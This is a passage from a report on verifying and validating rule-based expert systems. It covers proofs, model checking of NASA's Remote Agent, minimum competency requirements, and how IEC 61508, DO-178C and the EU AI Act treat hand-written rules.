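A proof can cover what happens when rules fire, because it can follow each rule's effect on working memory. However, it needs a precise statement to prove, and many expert systems have no exact definition of a correct answer. Rushby suggested instead proving a minimum competency requirement, which is a precise statement of how badly a system is allowed to perform. For example, a program that identifies aircraft might be required to treat any aircraft whose fire-control radar has locked on as hostile.

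He demonstrated the method on part of a toy expert system by Patrick Winston that packs groceries. It has these three rules:

- B4 puts a large item in a bag that is empty or holds only large items, if the bag isn't full.
- B8 puts a medium item in a bag that is empty or holds only medium items, if the bag isn't full.
- B12 puts a small item in any bag that isn't full.

Winston hadn't defined "full", so Rushby defined a full bag as one that holds six large, 12 medium or 24 small items. The heaviest large item weighs 4 pounds, and the heaviest medium and small items each weigh 2 pounds. A bag may break at 30 pounds, so the requirement is that every bag always weighs less than that.

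There are too many possible orders to test them all. The shop sells six kinds of item, so there are 6ʳ possible sequences of r items, and orders of up to 100 items give about 7.8 × 10⁷⁷ test cases. Rushby used induction instead. If every bag is safe at the start, and no rule can turn a safe bag into an unsafe one, then every bag is always safe.

At the start all the bags are empty, so they are safe. The proof then considers each rule:

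- Before B4 fires, the bag holds at most five large items, which weigh at most 5 × 4 = 20 pounds. Another one brings it to at most 24 pounds.
- Before B8 fires, the bag holds at most 11 medium items, which weigh at most 11 × 2 = 22 pounds. Another one brings it to at most 24 pounds.
- Before B12 fires, the bag may hold 14 small items that weigh 14 × 2 = 28 pounds. It is still safe and isn't full, so B12 can add another 2-pound item and bring it to 30 pounds.

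B4 and B8 preserve safety, but B12 doesn't. A failed step in an induction doesn't always mean that the accident can happen, because the program might never reach the state that the step starts from. In this case the program can reach it, because fifteen of the heaviest small items in an empty bag weigh 30 pounds, and B12 would keep adding them until the 24th brought the bag to 48 pounds. The shop needs either stronger bags or another condition in B12, such as requiring the bag to weigh less than 28 pounds before the rule fires.

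The proof that B4 and B8 are safe doesn't depend on the order in which the engine fires the rules, so it would still hold if a new version of the engine used a different conflict-resolution policy. The tests of the backpack program didn't protect against that kind of change.

The obstacle to proof is the effort it takes. Preece found that researchers had mostly proved properties of toy programs, such as this one and another that plays noughts and crosses, and that even these took a lot of work. The one industrial-scale success he lists came from IBM, which adapted Cleanroom, a development method it already used for conventional software.

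### Exploring every reachable state

Model checking automates more of the work. A model checker explores every state that a system, or a simplified model of it, can reach, looking for violations of a stated property (Menzies and Pecheur, 2004, *Verification and Validation and Artificial Intelligence*). If it finds one, it prints the steps that lead there.

Suppose the property is that the coolant system's valve eventually stops moving while the sensor readings stay the same. When the circuit is both leaking and hot, rules 2 and 3 lead the checker back to a state it has already visited, so it reports the loop and lists the rule firings that caused it. When several rules match at once, the checker tries each one, so it covers every order in which the engine could fire them.

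The number of states limits the method. Each additional yes-or-no fact can double that number, and parts that run side by side multiply it, so ten parts with ten states each can have ten billion combined states. People therefore usually check a simplified model that includes only what seems relevant to the property. Menzies and Pecheur warn that simplifying can remove something that matters. They add that building a suitable model often takes several attempts by someone who knows both the tool and the system well, and that stating the properties may require advanced mathematical training.

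### Remote Agent

Remote Agent was a NASA program that let a spacecraft run itself. In May 1999 it took control of Deep Space 1, a probe about 60 million miles from Earth. Menzies and Pecheur describe its main parts:

- The planner turned general goals into detailed activities, and made a new plan if a broken component ruled out the old one.
- The executive carried out the plan by issuing commands to the rest of the spacecraft.
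- The diagnosis system, built on a program called Livingstone, watched for faults, reported them to the executive and supplied simple remedies.

In 1997 Klaus Havelund, Michael Lowry and John Penix of NASA's Ames Research Center used the model checker SPIN to examine part of Remote Agent's executive. The executive ran several threads, which are sequences of instructions that take turns on the same computer. The researchers translated the code that coordinated these threads into SPIN's modelling language and found five previously unnoticed errors. Remote Agent's programmers said that they would not have found these errors otherwise, and that one error revealed a major flaw in the design.

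One error worked roughly as follows. A thread checked for changes and, if it found none, went to sleep until another thread sent it a signal. If the other thread made a change and sent its signal after the check but before the first thread was asleep, the signal had no effect, and the first thread went to sleep waiting for a signal that had already been sent.

A test would rarely hit such a short gap. Two threads of ten instructions each can interleave in 184,756 ways. Repeated tests may keep producing the same few interleavings, while a model checker tries all of them.

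Remote Agent was tested extensively for a year, but it froze when it first took control of the probe. Timing that had never occurred in the tests had deadlocked two threads in the executive, so neither could continue. SPIN had found the same kind of error in a different part of the program in 1997. NASA restarted Remote Agent two days later, and it completed all of its objectives.

The deadlock and the five errors from 1997 were all mistakes in coordinating threads, which could also occur in a conventional program with no planner or stored knowledge. None came from a false statement about the spacecraft, but the SPIN study didn't cover the planner or the diagnosis system, so this isn't evidence that the stored knowledge was correct.

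Model checkers can also examine stored knowledge. Pecheur and Reid Simmons used one, SMV, to check the kind of models that diagnosis systems reason with. Menzies and Pecheur think such models suit model checking because they are already abstract and so need little adaptation.

In tests of K9, an experimental planetary rover, a monitoring program compared each run of the rover's controller with what the plan required. This exposed a flaw in how the controller interpreted plans. The flaw then appeared in field tests before the developers had fixed it. The monitoring also revealed a potential deadlock.

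### Consistent rules can still be false

Researchers still look for much the same anomalies as in the 1980s. Dyoub and Lisi (2025), in *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation*, checked six fuzzy rules for a care robot whose patient refuses to take medicine. In a fuzzy rule, a condition such as "the illness is severe" can be true to any degree between 0 and 1. The rules use the severity of the illness and the patient's mental state to estimate the risk of harm. The robot then accepts the refusal, tries again later or tries again at once.

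Dyoub and Lisi split the six rules into 12 simpler ones and drew them as a Petri net, a diagram with circles for facts and bars for rules. A token in a circle means the fact holds, and a bar can fire when all the circles leading into it have tokens. They followed the tokens to draw a graph of the states the rules could reach. They found no incompleteness, circularity or redundancy.

Dyoub and Lisi then compared the rules with a reference model they had discussed with experts in the field, and found that the robot's rules ignored the long-term consequences of missing the medicine. Under these rules the robot would accept a refusal whenever the risk was low, but in the reference model it would try again later if the long-term consequences were moderate or serious. After they added the missing factor and rule, one of two numerical tests still failed, because the rules supported trying again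 later with a strength of 0.64 and the reference required more than 0.7.

This was a small example to illustrate the method, and Dyoub and Lisi had not yet built the complete system. But the rules had passed the structural checks even though they left out something that could matter a good deal to the patient. Preece points out that checkers examine only the form of the rules and have no access to knowledge about the real world.

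Checking a rule base for loops and gaps does not show whether its rules are true. If somebody replaced "low pressure" with "high pressure" throughout the coolant rules, the rules would still fit together in the same way. A checker would therefore report the same loops and gaps as before, even though the old rules are mostly right about leaks and the new ones are wrong.

Comparing the rules with an expert's reference model brings in knowledge from outside the program, but the model can have the same gaps as the rules, as can test cases from the same expert. A proof also depends on the facts it assumes. If the shop starts selling 5-pound melons as large items, B4 can put six of them in a bag and bring it to 30 pounds, even though the proof contains no mistake.

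Rushby repeats a claim that British ships in the Falklands war of 1982 failed to classify incoming Exocet missiles as hostile because the missiles' radar signature identified them as French, and France was an ally. If the claim is true, a proof that the software always followed its rules would have been correct but would not have protected the ships.

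## What engineering practice was proposed before trusting one?

The proof about grocery bags was possible only because somebody had first written down a weight that no bag may reach. Few developers of expert systems wrote anything so definite. Many said they couldn't, because nobody can specify in advance what counts as a good diagnosis or a good plan. Rushby agreed that some requirements may have to stay vague but saw no reason for the rest to be, so he proposed separating the two kinds.

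### Service, desired competency and minimum competency

Service requirements cover everything that doesn't call for expertise, such as the formats of inputs and outputs, the speed of the program and the explanations it must give. For the coolant system, they might include a fresh set of readings every second and a list of the rules behind each recommendation. Developers can state and test such requirements as rigorously as those for a payroll program. If they buy a shell to do part of this work, they need an equally precise specification from its supplier.

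The desired competency requirement states how well the system should do the expert part of its job, usually by comparison with people. Rushby gives the example of diagnosing a machine's faults "at the level of competence of factory experts". Two testers could easily disagree about whether a program meets that standard. The minimum competency requirement states how badly the system may perform. Rushby hoped developers could sometimes define this minimum precisely even when the desired level was imprecise.

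His main example is a program that SRI, his own institute, had built to plan how an army loads tanks, helicopters and other equipment onto transport aircraft. Crews sometimes drop this equipment by parachute, and heavy loads then move around inside the aircraft before they leave it. An ideal loading plan is hard to define and even harder to recognise, but the minimum requirement is clear: the aircraft's trim, or balance in flight, must stay within set limits at every stage of unloading. A separate program can check this by calculating the centre of gravity at each stage.

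Here is how such a check might work, with invented numbers. An aircraft weighs 60 tonnes and carries one vehicle of 6 tonnes and another of 3. The crew rolls each vehicle to a ramp 10 metres behind the aircraft's own centre of gravity and drops it from there. While both vehicles are aboard, the combined centre of gravity is

x = (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂) / (60 + w₁ + w₂)

where w₁ and w₂ are the vehicles' weights, and x₁ and x₂ are their distances behind the aircraft's own centre. After a drop, the terms for that vehicle disappear. The pilot can keep control while x is between −0.8 and 0.8 metres.

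One plan puts the heavy vehicle 2 metres ahead of the centre and the light one 4 metres behind the centre, so the light one leaves first. The other plan puts the light vehicle 4 metres ahead and the heavy one 2 metres behind, so the heavy one leaves first.

| Stage | x if the light vehicle leaves first | x if the heavy vehicle leaves first |
|---|---|---|
| Both vehicles in place | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| First vehicle on the ramp | 0.26 | 0.70 |
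| First vehicle gone | −0.18 | −0.19 |
| Second vehicle on the ramp | 0.91 | 0.48 |

Both plans balance perfectly at take-off, but the first exceeds the limit when the heavy vehicle reaches the ramp with nothing left aboard to offset it. The checking program can detect this without any information about how the planner chose the layout. It could also check every plan in service before anybody loads the aircraft.

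A proof would go further and show that the planner never produces an unsafe plan, but not that its plans are good. The desired requirement still matters, because a planner that leaves every vehicle on the ground never upsets the trim.

The approach works best when a bad answer is easy to recognise. A checker can't verify "there is a leak" from the answer alone. The plant's owner could still require that the valve never stay closed for more than a minute while the temperature is high. That would protect the circuit from overheating, but a stuck gauge could still make the program briefly close the valve on a healthy circuit.

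### Testing against a simulated machine

Someone still has to test whether the system reaches the desired level of competence, and testing it against experts is slow. In an early evaluation of MYCIN, the experts took a year to return all their booklets. For machines that engineers understand well, Rushby proposed testing against a mathematical model instead.

Such a model is often too slow to diagnose faults itself, but using it to test a diagnostic program is much easier. The tester breaks a part in the simulation, gives the resulting symptoms to the program and compares its answer with the fault. A circuit of 30 parts has 30 single faults and 435 pairs, so a computer could run all 465 tests and count the correct diagnoses without an expert judging any of them.

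The score applies only to faults that the model can represent. A simulation of the cooling circuit that passes the true pressure straight to the program will never produce a stuck gauge. The rules also need to be developed independently of the model. If developers derive the rules from the same model used to test them, a perfect score shows that they derived the rules correctly, but it can't reveal an error in the model because the rules will contain the same error.

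For systems without such a model, he suggested that testers look only for implausible answers. This lets them get through many more cases than in the trials of MYCIN and R1, where experts judged the quality of a few answers, which takes a lot of expert time. He also wanted every rule to fire in at least one test, and preferably to fail to fire in another. To expose dependence on conflict resolution, he proposed a test mode in which the engine follows every successful line of reasoning instead of stopping at the first. The shells of the time had no such mode, but some let testers repeat a case under different policies.

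### A simple formula to beat

Psychologists had found another standard of comparison in the 1950s and 1960s, when they studied how experts, mainly doctors making diagnoses, combined information. A linear formula, which multiplies each piece of information by a weight and adds up the results, often reproduced the experts' judgments well. Sometimes a formula fitted to an expert's judgments was more accurate than the expert.

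Rushby quotes results that Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan published in 1974 for predicting students' grade averages at the University of Oregon. The scores are correlations between predicted and actual grades, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship:

| Method of prediction | Correlation with actual grades |
|---|---|
| Expert judges, on average | 0.37 |
| Formulas fitted to the judges' own predictions | 0.43 |
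| Formulas with random weights | 0.51 |
| Formula with equal weights | 0.60 |
| Best formula, fitted to the actual grades | 0.69 |

The square of a correlation is the share of the variation in grades that a linear prediction can account for, which is about 14% for the judges, 36% for equal weights and 48% for the best formula. Their result may be weak evidence about experts in other fields, and Rushby doesn't describe the judges' qualifications. Unlike equal weights, the best formula needs a record of past outcomes, which the developer of a new system may not have.

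Equal weights can do so well because exact weights often make little difference once every item counts in the right direction. For example, if two test scores are uncorrelated and have equal variance, totals that count one score twice as heavily as the other correlate at 3/√10, or about 0.95, with totals that count them equally.

Dawes and Corrigan expected linear formulas to do particularly well when a higher value of each item points towards the same conclusion whatever the values of the other items, and when both the items and the outcome contain some noise. Grades meet these conditions fairly well, but a cooling circuit may not. Flow through the pipes is a good sign while the pump is on but may be a sign of trouble when the pump is off.

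Rushby knew of only one direct comparison between such formulas and an expert system, a study by Moninger and colleagues on forecasting hailstorm severity from radar images. Using 75 cases, they fitted a formula to each of seven human forecasters' predictions. On those cases, six of the seven formulas beat the expert system, and so did a formula fitted to the expert system's own predictions. On a larger set of 453, the expert system beat all eight formulas with a correlation of 0.38. However, a formula fitted to the actual outcomes of the original 75 cases scored 0.36, at a tiny fraction of the cost.

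Rushby drew two practical uses from this. A linear formula can set a minimum standard, since a complicated program has little point if it can't clearly beat a simple sum. It can also screen test cases. Testers send disagreements between the program and the formula to an expert, and they accept the other answers or check only a sample. Screening saves a lot of expert time, but it misses any case that both get wrong, such as a circuit drained for maintenance.

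A formula provides no explanation for its results and cannot detect exceptional cases. Rushby thought it might work well combined with an expert system, because the two seem to fail in different ways.

### Models before rules

These tests apply to existing programs, but Rushby also wanted to change how people build them. He compared rules to assembly language, the low-level code that instructs a processor step by step. Rules help a machine use knowledge efficiently, but they make that knowledge hard to examine. For critical work, he wanted developers to build an explicit model of the subject, let people scrutinise it, and only then convert it into a form that runs fast.

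A model of the cooling circuit might include the assumptions that water flowing in must either flow out or escape, and that a gauge shows the true pressure unless it is stuck. A reviewer can then see that if the reading is low but inflow equals outflow, the gauge is probably stuck, a case that rule 1 gets wrong. The review team would include a subject expert, a knowledge engineer, a tester and someone to run the meeting.

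In the satellite experiment described earlier, rules generated from a model did better than hand-written ones. But in 1988 Rushby still listed the general problem of generating rules from models, or checking rules against models, as future research.

For critical applications, he recommended abandoning rule-based systems that have no causal model behind them. That would exclude a program like MYCIN, however well it did against specialists. Human experts often have no explicit model either, but he replied that people also have common sense and self-awareness, and that society forgives them mistakes it won't accept from machines. His point about common sense and self-awareness fits these systems' record of brittleness. Society's lower tolerance for machine error is an attitude, though, and a hospital with no specialist on duty might reasonably prefer a program with a measured error rate to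 no advice.

### Rules in groups

Even a well-founded rule base needs changes, and a programmer who edits one rule may have to consider every other rule that uses the same facts. *A software engineering methodology for rule-based systems* (Jacob and Froscher, 1990) describes a way to limit this work by dividing the rules into groups and concentrating on the facts that pass between them.

A fact that only one group of rules produces and uses is local to that group. If other groups use a fact, the developers of the group that produces it must write an assertion stating what those groups may rely on. A programmer who changes a group has to understand its rules and keep its assertions true, but doesn't have to read the rest of the rule base.

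In the coolant system, rule 1 could form a diagnosis group and rules 2 and 3 a valve group. The diagnosis group passes the fact "suspected leak" to the valve group, with the assertion that the evidence is strong enough to justify closing a valve. Suppose an engineer later wants earlier warnings and considers letting rule 1 fire on any slight drop in pressure. This change would also start closing valves, which the engineer could easily miss without the assertion. Having seen the problem, the engineer can create a separate fact, "possible leak", for the display.

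For existing rule bases, Jacob and Froscher offer an algorithm that forms the groups automatically. The method depends on people writing accurate assertions and respecting them. It does not address faults inside a group, such as the loop between rules 2 and 3. Groups can also affect each other through the plant. For example, closing the valve changes the pressure that rule 1 reads, although no rule writes that pressure into working memory.

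### Guidance from three agencies

In the 1990s, American agencies tried to turn ideas like these into instructions. At NASA, Chris Culbert and colleagues from IBM taught workshops and advised projects. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Electric Power Research Institute, which does research for power companies, jointly paid a contractor, SAIC, to write the multi-volume *Guidelines for the verification and validation of expert system software* (NUREG/CR-6316). The Federal Highway Administration produced a draft handbook for road engineers, *Verification, Validation and Evaluation of Expert Systems* (1995).

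| Guidance | Main steps | Evidence | High-risk uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA, as French and colleagues describe it | Define the goal, tasks, users and scenarios; model each task's states; inspect the documents; test | Testable requirements, and failures counted against operating time | Separate measurements for safety, minimum service and minimum competency |
| SAIC | Classify the system, then follow the package for its class, component and stage of development | Results from the chosen techniques, with special tools for the knowledge base | Level of checking depends on complexity and the consequences of failure |
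| Federal Highway Administration | Have experts certify the specification; divide the rule base; prove properties of the parts; validate the knowledge; test | Proofs, agreement among experts, and success rates from samples | Separate sections on inference engines and estimates for very reliable systems |

NASA's version borrowed directly from Rushby. French and colleagues asked developers to separate competency from service tasks. For prototypes that might enter the space station's control centre, they proposed judging usefulness first, to avoid verifying programs that flight controllers didn't want. Developers would then have to show that a useful prototype's failure couldn't disturb other programs.

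The proposed tests of the Bus Loss Smart System, the fault monitor for the Space Shuttle, were simulations with at least one failure of every electrical bus, or power line. Testers would record the errors by severity and use them to estimate reliability. Including every bus is a good way to find gaps, but it makes failures far more common than in a real flight, so the error rate in these tests can't be used directly as the rate to expect in service.

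The nuclear guidelines were the most elaborate. SAIC identified 153 techniques for conventional software and found that they applied to every part of an expert system except the knowledge base. Johnson had been more pessimistic, writing that many conventional techniques were of little use for such systems. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because the knowledge base is what distinguishes an expert system from other software.

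SAIC's project also produced a method for choosing test scenarios, which Mirsky, Hayes and Miller tried on two nuclear expert systems. An experienced engineer made the final selection, so the method still relied on expert judgment about which situations matter. Another part of the project tested whether checking methods helped people find problems in knowledge bases. SAIC called it the first known experiment of its kind, which suggests that earlier recommendations had little evidence behind them.

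The highway handbook relied more on proof, which dividing a rule base makes practical. Twenty yes-or-no inputs have more than a million combinations. If the rules separate into four parts with five inputs each, there are only 4 × 32 = 128 combinations to consider, plus the 16 ways of combining the four parts' yes-or-no results.

When the procedures were applied by hand to PAMEX, a moderate-sized program of 327 rules that advises on road-surface maintenance, they revealed programming errors that PAMEX's developers and users hadn't known about. Field trials in several states were still to come.

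### What developers actually did

More than half of the projects in NASA's survey had no documented requirements. According to French and colleagues, more than 60% had trouble working out how much of a system their tests covered. Many of the developers interviewed did not know the existing techniques for measuring this coverage. Many were specialists in the system's subject matter with little programming experience.

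The flight controllers whom the consultants advised were usually the expert, developer and user of their own programs. Such a developer knows the job well but has nobody to question their assumptions. The controllers thought inspections took too much time and money, and their tests focused on functions and the user interface rather than safety. They regarded their programs as prototypes, and few had been certified for mission control.

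### Prototypes and products

Lydiard (1992), in *Overview of current practice and research initiatives for the verification and validation*, points out that the knowledge for these systems often exists only in the skills of practitioners, who make judgments they have never put into words. It may be impossible to tell beforehand which information is relevant. A team that has to set its requirements at the start may therefore choose the wrong ones.

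Rushby cites an experiment with conventional software that supports part of this argument. Prototyping took 45% less effort than working from specifications and produced programs that were easier to learn and use. But the programs built from specifications had more coherent designs and were easier to integrate with other software, which is important in an aircraft or a power station.

He therefore accepted prototypes as a way to discover requirements, but added that their value "does not sanction their release as products". Once a prototype has shown what users need, the team should write that down and build the product to meet it. Sometimes the prototype clarifies the problem well enough for the team to write the final version as conventional software.

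Lydiard describes the spiral model as a compromise in which a team repeats the same sequence of phases and reviews the results and risks in every cycle. This leaves room for exploration, but if each cycle adds functions to the existing system, the team has to verify and validate the whole system again.

Some researchers objected that AI software shouldn't have to be consistent or complete, because people aren't. Rushby thought this might be valid in research, but not for a program that advises pilots in an emergency. He concluded that the software with the strictest requirements should show the least "AI-like" behaviour.

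## What do safety standards and regulators require?

Rushby's proposals and the agencies' handbooks were advice that developers could ignore. A company selling the coolant adviser in Europe today would also have to deal with an industrial safety standard and the EU's law on artificial intelligence. Regulators can fine companies that break the law. A standard is voluntary unless a contract or a regulator makes it compulsory, although a plant's owner may refuse equipment that doesn't meet it.

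### Safety integrity levels

The main industrial standard is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission. It covers electrical and programmable equipment that performs a safety function, such as closing a valve when a cooling circuit leaks. The current edition dates from 2010.

Engineers estimate how dangerous a leak would be and how much of that risk the safety function must remove. The answer determines its safety integrity level, or SIL:

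| Level | Chance of failing when needed, for a function the plant rarely needs | Dangerous failures per hour, for a function in frequent or constant use |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

These figures suit parts that wear out, such as gauges and valves, because engineers can count how often they break. A wrong rule is a design fault and doesn't wear out. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a draft of the standard's next edition, acknowledges that nobody can generally put a probability on failures caused by design faults. It still lets a company claim the target if it has met all the standard's requirements. A SIL 2 rating for a rule base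 would therefore describe how carefully people had built and checked it, not its measured failure rate.

The requirements include tables that grade methods at each level. IEC (1997), a late draft of the first edition, defines four grades: highly recommended, recommended, no recommendation, and not recommended. A company may use a method graded "not recommended", but it must write down its reasons and agree on them with the assessor.

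### One line on artificial intelligence

The software architecture table in IEC 61508 lists "Artificial intelligence - fault correction". IEC makes no recommendation for or against it at SIL 1 and marks it "not recommended" at SIL 2, 3 and 4. The 2010 edition keeps these grades, as an engineer at the chip maker Analog Devices confirms in *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*. Lundteigen writes in *Functional Safety and IEC 61508*, a Norwegian university course text, that this edition does not permit AI. That is stricter than IEC's own definition of "not recommended", though a supplier who has to justify an exception to an assessor may see little difference.

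The IEC evidently had hand-written rules in mind. Its explanation of the line, reprinted by the Bureau of Indian Standards (2009), describes programs that predict faults, correct them and support supervisory actions. It suggests that developers might derive the rules directly from the specification and check them against it, and it cites a textbook on expert systems. The poor grade is surprising because the description is mostly favourable. The only hint of a reason is a reference to a warning elsewhere about correcting faulty data.

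The line also doesn't make clear what it covers. It seems to include a program that diagnoses a leak and closes a valve, but plants have long used hand-written logic for safety functions. IEC highly recommends ladder diagrams, a graphical way of writing such logic, at every level if programmers keep to a defined subset of the language. A ladder program can contain "if the pressure is low and the pump is on, close the valve", which is much like a coolant rule. The important difference is that a ladder program normally runs its logic in a fixed order, so it needs no conflict resolution. IEC's grades therefore make more sense as a judgement on inference engines than on if-then rules.

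### The coolant adviser under the industrial standard

Suppose a plant's engineers decide that closing the valve on a leak is a SIL 2 function. The company's easiest option is to have a simple conventional circuit close the valve and use the adviser only to suggest causes and repairs.

The company would then have to show that the adviser and the safety circuit are independent. The 61508 Association's *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010 (Edition 2)* (2023), a guide for assessors, explains that all the software counts as safety-related unless the design keeps failures in one part from affecting the other. If the two share a processor and the adviser can take up computing time, the company needs evidence that the circuit still gets enough.

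A program that only advises operators can still be safety-related, because IEC's definition of safety-related software includes functions that present information to people. If a plant's safety case relies on an operator closing a valve because the program recommends it, the program is part of the safety function.

If the company puts the adviser inside the function, it must justify using AI and then meet the rest of the standard. Several of those requirements bear directly on faults described earlier:

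- IEC highly recommends strongly typed languages, which make programmers declare what kind of data they are using. Such a language would probably have caught the misspelled fact in the program for the astronaut's backpack.
- It highly recommends dividing software into modules at every level. For a rule base, that would mean groups like those that Jacob and Froscher proposed.
- An engine bought from another supplier needs its own evidence. The company can show that the supplier followed the standard, that the engine has a good enough record in use, or that an assessment of its development makes up for the gaps.
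- Validation has to cover maintenance, foreseeable abnormal conditions and foreseeable misuse, so somebody should ask what the adviser does when a technician drains the circuit.
- After a change, IEC recommends validating the complete system again at SIL 2, and highly recommends it at SIL 3 and 4. Adding one rule is therefore no longer a small job.

The 1997 draft also requires developers to verify that application data is complete and has correct values, a provision that fits rule bases closely. Its example is a machine tool's parts program, which other software reads and carries out. IEC notes that in other contexts people would call such data a program. By the same reasoning, a company's rules need scrutiny even if it stores them in a file and calls them data.

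The hardware requirements may do more to address the stuck gauge than anything in the software tables. In Lundteigen's worked example, a safety function at SIL 2 uses a pressure transmitter with complex electronics, and 85% of the transmitter's failures are safe or detected. Under the usual method, the designers have to add a second transmitter. A coolant adviser with two gauges could at least detect when they disagree, if it had a rule for comparing them.

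The tables contain two other techniques that suit these programs. One is a "safety bag", a separate monitor that blocks unsafe actions without judging whether the main program has found the best one. This is much like checking a minimum competency requirement while the system runs, and IEC recommends it from SIL 2 upwards. The other is to record the paths that a program may take and make it fail safely if it departs from them. For the adviser, these paths would be approved sequences of rule firings. This could catch an unexpected interaction between rules, but it wouldn't help with the drained circuit, where rule 1 fires exactly as it would for a real leak.

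An independent assessor must review the validation plan. The guide calls for an assessor from a separate department at SIL 2 and from a separate organisation at SIL 3 and 4. But IEC's draft relies on subject experts to judge whether the safety requirements are correct, and they may overlook a case such as maintenance.

### A new edition, and a new meaning of AI

IEC is replacing the 2010 edition of IEC 61508. Voting on the new software part closes on 13 November 2026 (IEC, 2026), and The 61508 Association expects the third edition in early 2027 (*What is IEC 61508?*). The 2010 grades for AI therefore remain in force at the end of 2026.

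IEC's 2025 draft of the new edition mentions AI only in the opening scope section, which refers readers to guidance published elsewhere. Taken literally, this would remove the grades for AI as requirements, although neither the draft's list of changes nor the later list mentions deleting that line.

The draft also replaces the label "AI" with three "software technology classes" from ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report by IEC and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Class I is AI that developers can build and review using existing safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, which experts can identify. For class III, nobody can yet identify sufficient methods. According to BSI, the British standards body, the draft of the standard's general part applies to class I as it stands, but to class II only with the extra requirements in a companion document, ISO/IEC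 TS 22440.

A small rule base with a written specification and a predictable engine seems to belong in class I. Its developers would then have to meet the ordinary software requirements, without a special warning against their technique. This is arguably fairer than the old table entry, but the rules are no easier to analyse. An assessor might reasonably hesitate to put thousands of interacting rules with certainty factors in the same class.

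TR 5469 contains no binding requirements. Standards Australia's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), which adopts it unchanged, lists three subjects: AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect equipment controlled by AI, and AI used to design safety functions. A conventional trip circuit around the coolant adviser would be an example of the second. The companion document, which is meant to turn this guidance into requirements, is unfinished. The comment period for its part on examples, ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence*, closed in April 2026.

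Most current discussion concerns learned models. Ladkin (2024) observes in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* that people working on safety-critical systems now use "AI" to mean machine learning. Lundteigen's reasons for keeping AI out of safety functions also concern trained systems, whose training data stand in for a specification and whose code nobody can review in the usual way. Neither objection applies to the coolant rules, which an engineer can read and compare with a specification.

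The European standard for railway software has the same mismatch. Its architecture table has a line for "Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning". A draft amendment of April 2026, published in iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications*, justifies caution on the grounds that developers can't trace a learned model's behaviour back through the design to the system's requirements. It describes machine learning as the most relevant kind of AI for the standard and doesn't treat hand-written rules separately. A supplier of a rule-based controller could therefore face a restriction whose stated reason doesn't apply to its product.

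### Tracing every rule in an aircraft

Aviation regulators are stricter about where a rule came from. In 2011, RTCA, an American body that writes aviation standards, published *Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification*, known as DO-178C. The FAA and its European counterpart, EASA, accept it as a way to show that aircraft software meets their regulations. A manufacturer may propose another method, but would have to persuade the regulator that it is adequate.

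The standard has five software levels, from A for software whose failure could be catastrophic to E for software with no effect on safety. At levels A to C, developers must be able to trace the aircraft system's requirements through increasingly detailed software requirements to the code. They must also be able to trace the code back to those requirements, so that no code is present without a reason, and must link the requirements to tests.

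If the three coolant rules were used in an aircraft's cooling system, rule 1 might trace to a requirement to detect leaks, rule 2 to a requirement to limit coolant loss, and rule 3 to a requirement to prevent overheating. If an expert's rule of thumb traces to no higher requirement, the developers can record it as a "derived" requirement. They must then explain why it exists and pass it to the people who assess the safety of the whole system.

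This would have been a serious obstacle for the backpack program, whose specification Rushby and Crow had to reconstruct from its behaviour. But traceability alone wouldn't expose the loop between rules 2 and 3, because each rule has a valid origin. Developers following DO-178C also check that requirements are consistent with each other, and they would have to catch the conflict in that review.

Test coverage can also be misleading for rule-based systems. Developers must show that their requirements-based tests exercise the structure of the code. At level C, the tests must run every statement. At level A, developers must also show that each condition in a decision can independently affect its result. If the rules are data for an inference engine, a few rules might exercise all of the engine's code, so coverage could be complete even if hundreds of other rules never fired.

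DO-178C partly closes this gap with provisions for data files that change how software behaves. Developers can verify such a file separately from the program only if they have shown that the program correctly handles every file of the permitted form. That is realistic for a table of aircraft engine limits but not for a rule base, because developers would have to show that the inference engine behaves acceptably with every possible rule set. They would instead have to verify the inference engine and the rules together, and reassess the combination whenever a rule changed.

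EASA has acknowledged symbolic AI but concentrated on machine learning. Its first AI roadmap, in 2020, dealt with machine learning. *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023) added logic- and knowledge-based systems and hybrids of these with learned models. However, the detailed guidance EASA published in 2024 was for machine-learning applications, and its first proposed AI rules, released for comment in November 2025, also focused on machine learning. Those proposals were not yet binding, and they offered little help to someone certifying an expert system. DO-178C remains the more useful guide for a cockpit advisory system with hand-written rules.

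### Does the EU AI Act cover hand-written rules?

The EU's AI Act of 2024 is binding law, and its definition of AI includes systems that don't learn. To count as AI under the Act, a system must infer from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. It may adapt after deployment but doesn't have to. The Act's introductory text lists two families of techniques that allow inference: machine learning, and logic- and knowledge-based approaches that work from encoded knowledge.

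The same passage excludes systems based on rules that people alone have defined for carrying out operations automatically. This exclusion is hard to apply to expert systems, since people define all of their rules. The distinction is presumably whether the system infers anything. A timer that opens a valve at noon carries out a fixed instruction, while an inference engine that derives a suspected leak from low pressure, and then the need to close a valve, produces a conclusion that its input didn't contain.

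In February 2025, the European Commission tried to clarify which systems count as AI in *Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system*. The guidelines include early expert systems for medical diagnosis, which would cover programs like MYCIN. They exclude basic data processing, some systems that speed up mathematical optimisation, simple statistical predictions and "classical heuristics". Their example of a classical heuristic is a chess program that searches possible moves and scores positions by a fixed formula.

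That chess program and MYCIN don't seem to differ in principle, since both apply knowledge that people wrote down and neither learns. The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say. The coolant adviser's maker could argue that three fixed rules are too simple to count as an AI system. If the program had 300 rules, chained conclusions and certainty factors, it would look much more like the Commission's medical example.

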